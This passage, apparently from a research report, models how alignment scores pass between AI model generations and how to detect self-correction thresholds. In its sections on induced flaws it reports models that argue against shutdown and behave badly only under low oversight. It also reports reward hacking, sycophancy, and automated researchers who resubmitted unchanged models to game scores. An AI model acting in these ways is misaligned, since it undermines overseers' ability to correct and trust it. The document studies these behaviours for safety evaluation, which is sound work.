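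Limits also worsen the short-series bias in estimates of a. In *Nearly unbiased estimation of autoregressive models for bounded near-integrated stochastic processes*, Carrion-i-Silvestre, Gadea and Montañés simulated series of 200 observations and found that the estimates fell further below the true value as the limits tightened. Standard corrections generally removed only a small part of this bias. Their version of Andrews's median-unbiased method works better because it simulates only series that stay within the limits.

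Cavaliere showed that tests corrected for limits have less power, especially when the limits are close. They also rely on long series. With 50 observations and a ratio of 0.3, one of his corrected tests rejected true random walks 27 percent of the time, although the version for an unknown fixed point did so only 7 percent of the time. For nine alignment scores, the threshold again has to come from simulations of equally short series.

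Those simulations must apply the limit only to the recorded score, because a test ceiling doesn't limit the true score. If the true score is 0.5 above the ceiling, it has to fall by more than 0.5 before the recorded score changes. In Cavaliere's model, the limit applies to the series itself, so the next downward step shows immediately.

### Release thresholds

A release threshold can constrain the lineage itself, much as a government's currency band constrains an exchange rate. Suppose a developer discards every candidate that scores below the threshold and trains another from the same predecessor until one passes. If the test is accurate, this actually controls the measured trait, because discarded models have no descendants.

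The control works only near the threshold. For a random walk whose latest model is a distance u above it, the filter raises the next released model's expected score by

qφ(u/q)/Φ(u/q)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a standard normal value below the one given. With q = 0.1, the filter adds 0.08 at the threshold, 0.03 at a distance of 0.1 and less than 0.01 at a distance of 0.2. Further up, the lineage wanders freely. An evaluator who fitted a straight line to the released scores might find contraction toward a fixed point somewhere above the threshold, although no such point exists.

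Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. The measured trait will stay above the threshold as long as the developer keeps filtering, but the released scores aren't evidence that training corrects its own errors, and the protection ends if the developer drops the filter. Economists faced the same question with the franc, which returned from the edges of its band, but perhaps only because governments defended those edges.

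The filter does not control the lineage's scores if a failed model is withheld from the public but still helps train its successor. The published series then stays above the threshold because it omits the lineage's low scores.

Evaluation error weakens even a genuine filter. If the latest model's true score is at the threshold and q = r = 0.1, the next model to pass will have a measured score about 0.11 above the threshold on average. Only half of that gain is real, and the rest is test error that will not appear in a retest. If the developer instead retrains a failed model on scenarios like those in the test, its score may rise without any improvement elsewhere.

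### Traits that the filter does not measure

If random changes in two traits are unrelated, a filter on one leaves the other free to drift, even when the published score is steady. If the changes are related, the filter also moves the second trait. When the random steps in the two traits are equally large and have correlation κ, a filter that raises the measured trait by some amount changes the other by κ times that amount on average. The filter therefore partly protects the second trait if κ is positive and harms it if κ is negative.

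For example, suppose training lowers the measured trait by 0.05 per generation and the filter holds the trait steady by adding back 0.05 on average. With κ = −0.5, the filter lowers the second trait by 0.025 per generation. After 50 generations, the second trait is 1.25 lower and its odds of failure are about 3.5 times as high, while the published series has stayed level. A developer can look for this by running a second evaluation that isn't used in release decisions.

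### Choosing an extreme first model

Selection can also distort the start of a series. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates with the same recipe, tests each once, and starts a lineage from the one with the highest score. If the candidates' true scores and the evaluation error each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner scores about 0.22 above the average, and about 0.11 of that is evaluation error.

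The luck doesn't carry over to the next generation, so the second score is about 0.11 lower on average (regression to the mean), even if the lineage follows a random walk. The selected lineage loses as much in one step as the near-start lineage does in eight generations of real contraction. Its score then stays level on average, which looks like very fast contraction toward a nearby fixed point.

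The remedy is to retest the chosen model on new scenarios and exclude the score used to select it from the series. The same applies when an evaluator picks a lineage for study because its first published score was unusually high or low.

### Modelling the counts and the limits

An evaluator who has each generation's failure count can model it directly instead of converting pass rates to log-odds. In the simplest version, the number of failures among N scenarios follows a binomial distribution with failure probability 1/(1 + eˣ). This gives each generation the right sampling error and makes it possible to use a result of zero failures, which would otherwise give infinite log-odds. Zero failures in 1,000 scenarios put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, or x above 5.8, but set no upper limit on x.

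Like any formula for sampling error, the binomial gives only the minimum error. The choice of error distribution also matters. *On observation distributions for state space models of population survey data* (2011) fitted four observation error distributions to aerial counts of red kangaroos and found that the conclusions could differ markedly between them. In simulations, the correct distribution could typically be identified when there were repeated counts, but without repeats the method often selected the wrong one.

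A censored likelihood can account for a hard ceiling on evaluation scores. For each score at the ceiling, the evaluator uses the probability of a score that high or higher, instead of treating the score as exact. This removes the false pull away from the ceiling, provided the rest of the model is right, but it can't recover the movements hidden by the ceiling. If all nine scores are at the ceiling, the data are compatible with contraction, a random walk and runaway improvement.

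### Harder items and item-response models

Recovering the lost information takes items that the models still sometimes fail. An item-response model, a method from educational testing, gives each test item its own difficulty. The probability P that a model with trait level x passes item i follows

ln(P/(1 − P)) = αᵢ(x − βᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the item's difficulty and αᵢ measures how sharply it separates better models from worse ones. The item's information about x is αᵢ²P(1 − P), which is highest when P is one half. About 400 independent items with a 50 percent pass rate are therefore as informative as 10,000 similar items with a 99 percent pass rate.

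If evaluators give enough of the same items to different generations, they can place easy and hard items on one scale and still compare all the generations after the easy items saturate. This method assumes that every item measures the same trait. But a hard test built from elaborate attempts to trick a model may measure its resistance to trickery more than its everyday behaviour, and the two may contract at different rates.

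Companies extend their tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests. It also introduced a set of longer conversations about election integrity, in which Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models saturate the hard items too, the benchmark no longer works as a measure. Harder items therefore help only temporarily if a lineage keeps improving.

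### Reporting rejected models

The best remedy for release filtering is to publish the scores of every candidate, including those the developer discarded. Regressing all the candidates' scores on their predecessors' scores estimates the unfiltered succession map, because the data then include everything training produced from each predecessor before the filter was applied. The predecessors all passed the filter, but this does not bias the estimate if their scores are accurate. If their scores are inaccurate, those that passed are too high on average, and the evaluator should use scores from retesting the predecessors instead.

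Rejected models also add data without extra training. In a lineage that stays near its threshold, they may outnumber the released ones. If the latest model is exactly at the threshold and there is no drift, half of all candidates fail an accurate test. With a drift of −0.05 per generation and q = 0.1, 69 percent fail. Even the number of rejections would therefore help reveal a decline that is not visible in the released scores.

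If the developer publishes only the threshold, an evaluator can still divide the likelihood of each released score by the candidate's probability of passing. This correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise below the threshold, where no published scores exist to check it. It also assumes that the developer applied the same threshold every time and trained each replacement with the same recipe.

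## Nonlinear maps and deliberate perturbation

Christiano's basin of attraction has an edge, because only an agent that is already corrigible enough would want its successors corrected. A linear succession map can't represent that edge, since if the retention factor a is below 1, the map moves every score toward the fixed point θ, however low the score is. A map that includes the edge must be nonlinear, and evaluators can detect the nonlinearity only by studying models that score far from θ.

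### A map with two stable points

Some training methods would make the map nonlinear. Suppose a model answers each training question three times, and its successor learns whichever kind of answer, flawed or sound, appears at least twice. If each answer is flawed with probability p, the successor learns a flawed answer with probability 3p² − 2p³. A flaw rate of 0.4 then falls to about 0.35, while a rate of 0.6 rises to about 0.65. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a similar possibility for methods that train a model to agree with itself. These methods can suppress a flaw if aligned behaviour dominates the consensus, and can otherwise reinforce it.

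The following map adds such an edge to the running example:

f(x) = x − 0.1x(1 + x/1.5)(1 + x/3)

The map returns three scores unchanged, 0, −1.5 and −3. At 0, where the failure rate is 1 percent, the slope is 0.9, as in the linear example. The slope is also 0.9 at −3, where the failure rate is about 17 percent, so this is a second stable point. At −1.5, where the failure rate is 4.3 percent, the slope is 1.05 and deviations grow by 5 percent per generation. This score is the threshold between the two basins, so lineages above it tend toward 0 and lineages below it tend toward −3.

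Noise can also carry a lineage over the threshold. Kramers's formula, a standard approximation from physics, suggests that a lineage settled near 0 would cross about once in 25,000 generations if the generation noise q is 0.1, and about once in a few hundred if q is 0.2.

### Why scores near the fixed point are uninformative

Multiplying out the map gives

f(x) = 0.9x − 0.1x² − 0.022x³

Close to 0, the squared and cubed terms are tiny, so the map is nearly the line 0.9x. At x = −0.3, the map and the line differ by 0.008. With q = 0.1, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs roughly 880 transitions to detect that difference with 80 percent power. At x = −2, the difference is 0.22 and about two transitions are enough.

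An endless series near 0 would determine the map's slope and curvature there, but it could not locate the threshold without an assumption about the map's shape. Another map might follow 0.9x exactly down to −1 and bend only below that. If the evaluator assumes the map is cubic, the local slope and curvature help locate the threshold, but the answer depends on that assumption as much as on the data.

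Ecologists have the same difficulty with a common model in which a population of size N grows at the per-capita rate r[1 − (N/K)ᶻ], where K is its stable size and z sets the shape of the curve. Near K, the rate at which the population returns to K depends only on the product rz. A population with r = 0.1 and z = 1 therefore looks almost the same near K as one with r = 0.02 and z = 5, but the second recovers from very low numbers only a fifth as fast. Combinations with the same rz form a likelihood ridge, and only observations far from K can distinguish them.

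The ecological counterpart of the threshold is a strong Allee effect, in which a population below some density shrinks instead of recovering. Gregory (2010) found few studies with empirical evidence that low density reduces the growth of a whole population. One study found a weak effect in island foxes, whose growth rate fell but never became negative. Weak recovery at low scores therefore does not prove that a threshold exists. In the curved map, a lineage loses nearly 10 percent of a small deviation per generation but only 2.2 percent of a deviation of −1. A different map could show the same slowing without recovery ever turning into decline.

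### Building a ladder of deficits

A developer can look for the threshold directly by deliberately creating models with known alignment deficits, called model organisms, and letting each help train one successor under the same recipe. The average change from each starting level x estimates f(x) − x.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) produced 16 of its 32 datasets by inserting examples of bad behaviour into real training data at controlled fractions, a method that would suit such a ladder. A larger fraction may not lower the alignment score proportionally, so the developer still has to measure each starting model and retest any model chosen for its score.

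The table shows what a ladder can reveal under the curved map. The last two columns give large-sample approximations of the number of transitions needed for 80 percent power, assuming known starting scores, perfect evaluation and q = 0.1.

| Starting score | Failure rate | Expected change, curved map | Expected change, line 0.9x | Transitions to reject the line | Transitions to show the direction of change |
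|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.3% | +0.022 | +0.030 | 880 | 133 |
| −1 | 2.7% | +0.022 | +0.100 | 11 | 126 |
| −2 | 6.9% | −0.022 | +0.200 | 2 | 126 |
| −2.4 | 10.0% | −0.029 | +0.240 | 1 | 75 |

The developer needs only a few transitions from −2 to reject the line, because the line predicts a large recovery that doesn't happen. But this result alone would not show that self-correction has ended, since a map with no threshold could also produce a very small recovery. To show that a model at −2 tends to train a worse successor, the developer has to distinguish an average fall of 0.022 from zero, which takes 126 transitions.

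Even the two-transition figure holds only if the developer already knows the slope near 0. Extending the line to −2 turns an error of 0.05 in the slope into an error of 0.1, almost half the difference to be detected.

Evaluation error increases the number of transitions needed, since each observed change contains the errors of two scores. With r = 0.1, the number rises from 126 to 376. Evaluating every model five times reduces it to 176. Flawed models need fewer scenarios per evaluation because they fail more often. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 1,550 scenarios at −2, compared with 10,000 at the fixed point.

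The rungs also need to be closer together than the linear model suggests. When the map is a straight line, widely separated starts on both sides of θ give the best estimates. Under the curved map, a model at +1 trains a successor that is 0.22 lower on average, and a model at −4 trains one that is 0.22 higher. A line through these two results has a slope of 0.91 and a fixed point at −1.5. The developer would conclude that lineages converge on −1.5, when they actually move away from it. The developer needs intermediate rungs to detect this mistake.

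### Searching for the threshold

With a fixed budget, it makes sense to start with a coarse ladder and then add models where the direction of change is in doubt. Simple bisection, which tests the midpoint and then discards half the range, would be unreliable. Between the two stable points, the expected change is at most 0.029. Even at that maximum, a single transition goes the wrong way 39 percent of the time, so bisection would often discard the half that contains the threshold.

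A better procedure keeps all the results and refits the map after each round. Suppose the developer runs half of the transitions from −0.63 and half from −2.37, where the expected changes are largest in each direction. The line joining the two average changes crosses zero near the threshold. Fieller's method gives a confidence set for this crossing, as it does for the fixed point of a linear map. The set is typically unbounded with fewer than 48 transitions. With 100, it runs from about −2.3 to −0.7, or from a failure rate of 9 percent to 2 percent.

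Later rounds can use starts closer to the estimated threshold. If the developer already knew the map's slope there, placing every start near the threshold would give the same precision with fewer than half as many transitions. Some starts farther away are still needed to estimate the slope.

This threshold is hard to find because lineages leave it slowly. If the slope at the threshold were 1.5 instead of 1.05, locating it to the same precision would take about a hundredth as many transitions. A ladder is therefore much better at finding abrupt thresholds than gentle ones. But gentle thresholds give the developer more time to react, because a lineage that crosses one deteriorates by only a few hundredths per generation at first.

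### One step or many

The ladder uses single transitions, but the developer could instead start a few lineages near the suspected threshold and follow them for several generations. The two designs are almost equally efficient for finding the direction of change. Close to the threshold, the total change over one run of eight generations gives nearly the same evidence as eight single steps from the same start.

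The developer can run single steps all at once and choose where each one starts. A long run needs only one induced flaw, but noise soon moves it to other scores. It is also slow to produce a clear result. A lineage that starts 0.3 above the threshold moves on average only 0.13 further away in eight generations, less than half the noise accumulated over that time.

The ladder assumes that the next score depends only on the present one, and long runs are still necessary to check this. A model trained to a score of −1 may not produce the same successors as a model that drifted to −1 over many generations. The developer can fit the map to single steps and then check whether it predicts the later generations of a few long lineages.

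### Experiments on alternative stable states

Ecologists have tried to settle similar questions by experiment. Lakes, forests and other ecosystems sometimes shift abruptly between contrasting states, which could mean that both are stable under the same external conditions. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can provide hints of alternative stable states, but that experiments and models are essential.

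Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, explain that abrupt changes over time may come not only from alternative stable states but also from an abrupt, reversible response to the environment or from a long cycle. Researchers had often cited shifts in the northern Pacific as an example of alternative stable states, until longer records suggested that the shifts were part of a regular cycle.

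The review covers 35 experiments of four kinds. In discontinuity tests, researchers raise and lower an environmental condition to see whether the system switches at different levels on the way up and down. In non-recovery tests, they disturb the system and see whether it returns. In divergence tests, they start otherwise identical systems from different states, as in the ladder. In random divergence tests, identical systems end up in different states by chance.

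| Test | Alternative states found | No alternative states | Unsuitable experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-recovery | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Schröder and colleagues most often judged an experiment unsuitable because it was too short. They required each state to persist until all the original individuals had been replaced, since long-lived organisms can preserve a temporary difference for years. In an AI lineage, the individual is replaced at every generation, so one transition meets this requirement. But one successor that still has most of a deficit doesn't show that the deficit is permanent, because slow contraction would look the same.

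A negative result can also mislead. Two different starts may lie in the same basin, or a disturbance may be too weak to push the system over the threshold. Schröder and colleagues thought weak disturbances were unlikely to explain the negative results they reviewed, because most experimenters had removed a species entirely or cleared the whole space. Alignment experiments would usually use weaker disturbances. If all the induced deficits in the example were smaller than 1.5, every lineage would tend to recover, and the developer might wrongly conclude that recovery has no limit.

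The number of basins can also depend on external conditions. In one set of pond experiments, communities with different starting ratios of predators to prey diverged only at intermediate nutrient levels. By analogy, a lineage that has one basin under one training recipe may have several under another.

Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, compared with three of nine in the field. Schröder and colleagues could not tell whether the laboratory made these states easier to detect or created them artificially. Developers who found a threshold in small research models would face the same uncertainty about whether it also exists in their production models.

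### Predictions tested on flour beetles

A long series of experiments on flour beetles shows that a fitted map can work well in favourable conditions. The researchers kept the beetles in small bottles of flour and counted the larvae, pupae and adults every two weeks. Their model predicts each count from the previous one, and its nonlinearity comes mainly from cannibalism. Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues (2005) review the experiments in *Nonlinear stochastic population dynamics* and advise using few parameters, because a model with too many for the available data cannot be tested.

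In *Nonlinear Demographic Dynamics*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1995) combined the model with a statistical method for fitting it. They estimated the parameters from undisturbed cultures, then predicted the next count in nine cultures whose populations the experimenters had altered. The predictions were close, although the fit used no data from those nine. This is a stronger test than fitting a separate curve to each culture, and a developer could copy it by leaving some rungs of a ladder out of the fit and predicting them.

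In a later experiment, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1997, *Transitions in population dynamics*) set the death rate of adult beetles at several levels where the model predicted different long-term behaviour. The populations changed between stable numbers and cycles as predicted. The researchers had moved the system to conditions where competing models' predictions clearly differed, rather than trying to infer everything from small fluctuations around one equilibrium.

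Alignment researchers would have less to work with than the ecologists who studied beetles. Those ecologists had accurate counts and generations that took weeks, and they already understood the biology well enough to write down a plausible map. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model's alignment affects its successor's.

### Controls for the perturbation itself

The extra training that induces a flaw might also reduce the model's general ability, alter its writing style or make its weights less stable, and any of these changes could affect the successor. The developer therefore needs a control model that has had the same extra training without acquiring the flaw.

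The beetle researchers used a control of this kind to test whether small disturbances could calm chaotic swings in larval numbers. In three cultures, they added three adults whenever there were at most 150 larvae and at most three adults, conditions in which the model was especially sensitive. In three more, they added three adults at all other times. The swings shrank sharply only in the first group, although the second received beetles more often, so the extra adults alone could not explain the result. Three undisturbed cultures also continued to fluctuate widely.

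*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five flawed models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with aligned answers. One flawed model ignores risks the user has mentioned, and another argues against being shut down. Comparing successors of each pair would remove the effect of the extra training if that effect is the same with and without the flaw. The flaws appear only when the model's instructions suggest low oversight, so an evaluator would also have to test successors under those instructions.

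With a control group the same size as the flawed group, the developer needs four times as many transitions in total to estimate the difference between the groups as precisely as a single average. Several rungs can share one control group if they use the same induction procedure. With four rungs, the best allocation gives the control group twice as many models as each rung.

General ability needs its own check, and a standard pass mark may be too lenient. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, rejected training methods that significantly reduced a model's ability, but instruction-following scores still fell with all ten methods they reported, in several cases by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Their check generally missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A similar loss in a ladder experiment could easily affect how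 well a model trains its successor.

### Whether an induced flaw behaves like a natural one

The strongest reason to doubt a ladder is that an induced flaw may be easier to remove than a natural one with the same score. The brief training that induced the flaw may have changed the model only superficially, so that any further training would weaken it. If successors start from their predecessors' weights, this weakening would look like self-correction.

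Africa and Mani provide some evidence for the concern. They induced flaws in open models, then trained each flawed model on answers it had generated. This resembles one step of succession, with the same model as parent and child. Across 108 flawed models and seven training methods, the step generally reduced both reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) and emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples). Much of this reduction occurred even when they did not select the most consistent answers for training.

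Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, usually became worse. Depending on the method, the training reduced it in only 12 to 42 percent of runs. The difference shows that further training doesn't remove every induced flaw and that no single retention factor would describe these models.

Africa and Mani excluded models in which the first stage had not produced the intended flaw. This is reasonable, but regression to the mean will then make later scores look somewhat better even without repair. The selection can't explain why sycophancy grew, so that result is more convincing than the reductions.

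Two models can also reach the same score by different routes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned responses 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. The medical and sports models are only 0.03 apart in log-odds, so they would share a rung on a ladder, but their similar scores don't guarantee that their successors would be equally similar. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that the results of a different kind of research, on models' internal workings, depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the flaw into the model.

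Natural flaws may also be harder to measure than induced ones. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found, and that it could not identify a single root cause. A developer who induces a flaw knows at least one cause and what to test for.

In practice, the developer can create each rung in several ways and compare the successors. Suppose the expected change varies between routes with a standard deviation of 0.1. With three routes and 25 models per route, the standard error of the average change is 0.059, twice the largest change the developer needs to detect between the two stable points. Adding more models per route would hardly help. The developer would need at least 75 routes to show the direction of change reliably, which is probably impractical. If the routes disagree this much, the developer can still use the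 ladder to detect a large departure from the line, but not to locate a gentle threshold. Including even a few naturally flawed models would show whether the induced ones are a reasonable substitute.

### Automated researchers as one step of succession

In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small open models. Five copies worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the target model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

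The result for each test is the closed fraction:

(score after training − score before)/(perfect score − score before)

A value of 1 means a perfect score, and 0 means no improvement. The best methods improved scores for all ten failures on tests the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

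The study measures how far one particular researcher, Claude Opus 4.8, can repair a given deficit in another model. Estimating a retention factor requires varying the alignment of the model that does the training, but the study varied only the target and the failure. Its result therefore corresponds to a single point on the succession map, and estimating a slope requires at least two. For this reason, the 85 percent figure should not be read as a contraction rate, which would imply a retention factor of 0.15.

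The closed fraction also measures distance from a perfect score, which need not be the fixed point. It describes the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and Chen and colleagues note that choosing the maximum biases it upward. A lineage under one fixed recipe would not benefit from this selection at every step. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

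The study's rules excluded one of the main ways a flaw could pass between generations. Automated researchers could not train the target on their own answers or a stronger model's, and most methods used the target's own output. This made it easier to attribute improvements to the method. In ordinary succession, however, a developer may train a new model directly on the old model's answers, which could pass on the old model's flaws.

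A smaller experiment in the same study more closely resembles succession. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The data used to train the best version came from simple templates and public datasets. The experiment covers one transition with one parent, and people had already given the early version some alignment training.

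A developer could turn this experiment into a ladder by keeping the target and the rules fixed and varying the alignment of the automated researcher. Several versions of Sonnet 5 with induced deficits would each train the same early model, alongside matched controls. The developer would have to record every successor before the monitors reject any, because a flawed researcher might cheat more often. In the original study, the monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

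### Plateaus that do not last

A lineage that stays at the same score for several generations may be close to a threshold rather than at a stable fixed point, since the expected change is near zero in both places. In one of the beetle cultures, for example, a random disturbance left the population near an unstable equilibrium for about ten weeks before it returned to large cycles. Costantino and colleagues note that someone who had stopped counting after 26 weeks might have concluded that the population was stable.

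Several traits with different contraction rates can produce a plateau without any threshold. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that alignment failures differ in how easily they can be fixed. The automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, but 23 and 29 percent for sycophancy in two runs of the full system, although the target models also differed.

Suppose the alignment score is the sum of two traits, each with its own retention factor and a fixed point at 0. The total starts at −1. In one lineage, the first trait starts at −0.6 with a retention factor of 0.5, and the second starts at −0.4 with a retention factor of 0.98. In another, the first starts at −0.9 with a retention factor of 0.5, and the second starts at −0.1 with a retention factor of 1.1, so the second deficit grows. The table gives the expected totals.

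| Generation | Fast and slow recovery | Fast recovery and slow runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −0.36 | −0.19 |
| 8 | −0.34 | −0.22 |
| 30 | −0.22 | −1.74 |

A straight line fitted to the first lineage's expected scores through generation 8 has a retention factor of 0.53 and a fixed point at −0.35. That fixed point is too pessimistic as an estimate of the long-run level, because the fast trait has almost finished recovering by then but the slow one has a half-life of 34 generations. The second lineage's failure rate would be above 5 percent and still rising by generation 30, even though this lineage looks safer because it seems to have settled at about −0.2. During the apparent plateau, the expected scores of both lineages change by less than the noise of one generation.

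Because of these mixtures, an induced flaw is also a poor guide to a natural one. If the induction mainly affects a trait that recovers quickly, the ladder will show fast contraction. In an old lineage, the fast traits will already have lost most of their deficit, and what remains will be in the slow traits. In the first lineage above, the slow trait makes up 40 percent of the deficit at the start and about 99 percent after eight generations.

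Measuring each trait separately helps, but slow growth in one trait would still take a long time to detect. In the second lineage, the growing trait worsens by only 0.11 over eight generations. Instead of waiting, a developer could induce a deficit of 1 in that trait alone. The successor's deficit would then be 0.1 larger on average, and seven transitions would be enough to detect the growth.

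## Training recipes that change between generations

The ladder experiments rely on one training recipe throughout, as do all the estimates before them. A developer who builds a new generation usually also changes the data, the training methods or the size of the model. Each transition then has its own succession map:

x(t+1) = θ(t) + a(t)[x(t) − θ(t)] + w(t+1)

where w(t+1) has standard deviation q(t). An evaluator who ignores these changes can mistake the effect of a recipe for an effect of inheritance, the influence of a predecessor's alignment on its successor.

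### A new recipe at every step

Eight transitions give the evaluator eight observed changes, but the model now has 24 unknowns, a retention factor, a fixed point and a noise level for each recipe. Even perfect scores don't help. For any retention factor a other than 1, the fixed point

θ(t) = [x(t+1) − a·x(t)]/(1 − a)

reproduces the observed step exactly. If the score falls from 1 to 0.9, the recipe may have kept 90 percent of a deviation from 0, or 50 percent of a deviation from 0.8. It may also have a = 1.1 and be driving the lineage away from a fixed point at 2. Since every step fits exactly, the likelihood grows without limit as q(t) approaches zero, so maximum likelihood gives no answer. Each further generation adds one observation and three unknowns.

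Counting unknowns is only a rough guide. If only the noise level changes, the evaluator has ten unknowns and eight changes, but a long series determines a and θ because the noise level doesn't affect the expected score. If only the fixed point changes, the evaluator again has ten unknowns, but no amount of data determines a, because the formula above works for any constant a.

### One change that hides contraction

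Suppose a lineage loses half of every deviation per generation (a = 0.5) and stays at its fixed point of 0 for four transitions, after which a better recipe moves the fixed point to 1. The expected scores are 0 through generation 4, then 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94. Regressing each score on the previous one gives a slope of 1.02, so a lineage that contracts very fast looks like a random walk. With a = 0.9, the slope is 1.25, and the improvement looks like a deviation that grows every generation.

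The regression treats the scores before and after the change as deviations from one average. Low scores then follow low scores and high scores follow high scores, which looks like persistence. In a long, settled series where the fixed point shifts by Δ halfway through, the slope converges to

(aV + Δ²/4)/(V + Δ²/4)

where V is the long-run variance. For a = 0.5, q = 0.1 and Δ = 1, this is 0.97, and the apparent half-life is 27 generations instead of one.

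Economists know this problem from Perron (1989), *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Perron showed that standard tests cannot reject a random walk when a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break, and that a longer series doesn't solve the problem. He then designed tests that allow for a break. When he allowed for a sudden change of level at the 1929 crash, the tests rejected a random walk for 11 of 14 macroeconomic series. They also rejected it for postwar output when he allowed growth to slow after the 1973 oil price shock.

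His conclusion depends on treating the two breaks as outside events rather than as unusually large random steps. Zivot and Andrews disputed that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. An economist who picks 1929 after looking at the data has in effect searched for the best date. When they corrected for that search, they found weaker evidence against a random walk. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* also presents tests for a break at an unknown date.

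AI developers have an advantage here because they can list the important recipe changes from their training records before they look at the scores. An outside evaluator without those records may be tempted to place a break at the largest jump. This would make many random walks look like contraction toward two successive levels, because the largest random step would then count as a change of level instead of as evidence against contraction.

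### Steady improvement that looks like slow contraction

The opposite mistake arises when the recipe improves a little every time. Suppose the fixed point rises by g per generation. The lineage follows it, and the gap between them settles where the pull toward the fixed point closes as much of it as the movement opens:

lag = g/(1 − a)

From then on, the score also rises by g per generation. With a = 0.5 and g = 0.07, the lag is 0.14.

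An evaluator who assumes an unchanged recipe can explain the same rise differently. Over eight generations, a lineage with a = 0.97 and a fixed point 2.66 above its first score would stay within 0.03 of the first lineage's expected path. But the first lineage contracts fast toward a point just above it, while the second contracts slowly toward a distant one.

If the developer stopped improving the recipe, the first lineage would rise by only another 0.07, while an evaluator who believed the second explanation would expect another 2.1. The odds of failure would then fall by about 7 percent, while the evaluator would expect them to fall by 88 percent.

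### What the evaluator can assume instead

To estimate anything, the evaluator has to restrict how the recipes differ. The table shows how several restrictions affect the estimates for the lineage that starts 1 above its fixed point, with a = 0.9, q = 0.1 and eight transitions. In every row, the evaluator sees the true scores and assumes one common a. The true fixed point stays at 0, but the evaluator doesn't know that. The figures are large-sample approximations.

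| Assumption about the fixed point | Standard error of a |
|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.18 |
| Changes once, after four transitions | 0.31 |
| Changes after every two transitions | 0.56 |
| Changes every time, without restriction | no estimate |
| Depends on a recipe feature that alternates | 0.18 |
| Depends on a recipe feature that rises steadily | 0.47 |

The simplest case is a recipe that stays constant for blocks of generations. The evaluator can then measure how successive scores within a block approach that block's fixed point, which requires at least two transitions per block. Shorter blocks leave less contraction to observe and worsen the short-series bias. A real change of recipe slightly offsets this by giving the lineage a new distance to cover. If the change leaves the lineage 1 away from the new fixed point, the error falls from 0.31 to 0.28.

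The last two rows use a measured feature of the recipe, such as the number of hours people spent reviewing training data. If z(t) is that feature, the evaluator can assume

θ(t) = c + βz(t)

and estimate c and β instead of a separate fixed point for every generation. Whether this works depends on how the feature varies. A feature that goes up and down costs almost nothing, because its pattern looks nothing like the smooth approach to a fixed point. A feature that rises every generation could explain much of the lineage's own movement, so the evaluator can't tell which caused it. Developers who want to learn about inheritance should therefore alternate between more and less of an ingredient rather than increase it steadily.

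Developers may also choose the recipe in response to the last score. Suppose a lineage would otherwise follow a random walk, but the developer adds enough alignment training after each low score to remove 10 percent of the shortfall, and reduces it enough after each high score to remove 10 percent of the excess. The series then has a = 0.9, as in the running example, but the correction comes from the developer rather than from inheritance, as with a release threshold. Including z(t) in the regression can't separate the developer's correction from inherited contraction, because z(t) is an exact function of the score.

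### Recipes that change smoothly

The assumption that a fixed point moves gradually is too weak on its own, although it seems reasonable when developers make many small changes. A settled lineage from the running example, with an unchanged recipe, a = 0.9 and q = 0.1, has exactly the same distribution of scores as a lineage with a = 0.5, generation noise of 0.075 and a wandering fixed point. That fixed point keeps 90 percent of its own deviation each generation and receives random steps of 0.099.

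Both descriptions give a long-run variance of 0.0526 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive scores. If the noise is normally distributed, they agree on everything else too, so even an endless series of scores measured without error could not distinguish them. Inheritance corrects errors slowly in one description, while in the other it corrects them quickly and the recipe changes slowly. To tell which is right, the evaluator needs outside information about how fast the recipe changes, for instance from experiments that compare recipes directly.

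If the evaluator somehow knows a, each transition provides a reading of the fixed point, [x(t+1) − a·x(t)]/(1 − a), with an error of q/(1 − a). In the running example this error is 1, so the evaluator has to average over many generations. Averaging over too many, however, blurs the movement of the fixed point. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved how far any method can get with this compromise in a model with one score and normal noise. Over a certain range of movement, the typical error is of the order of

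[q/(1 − a)]^(2/3) × g^(1/3)

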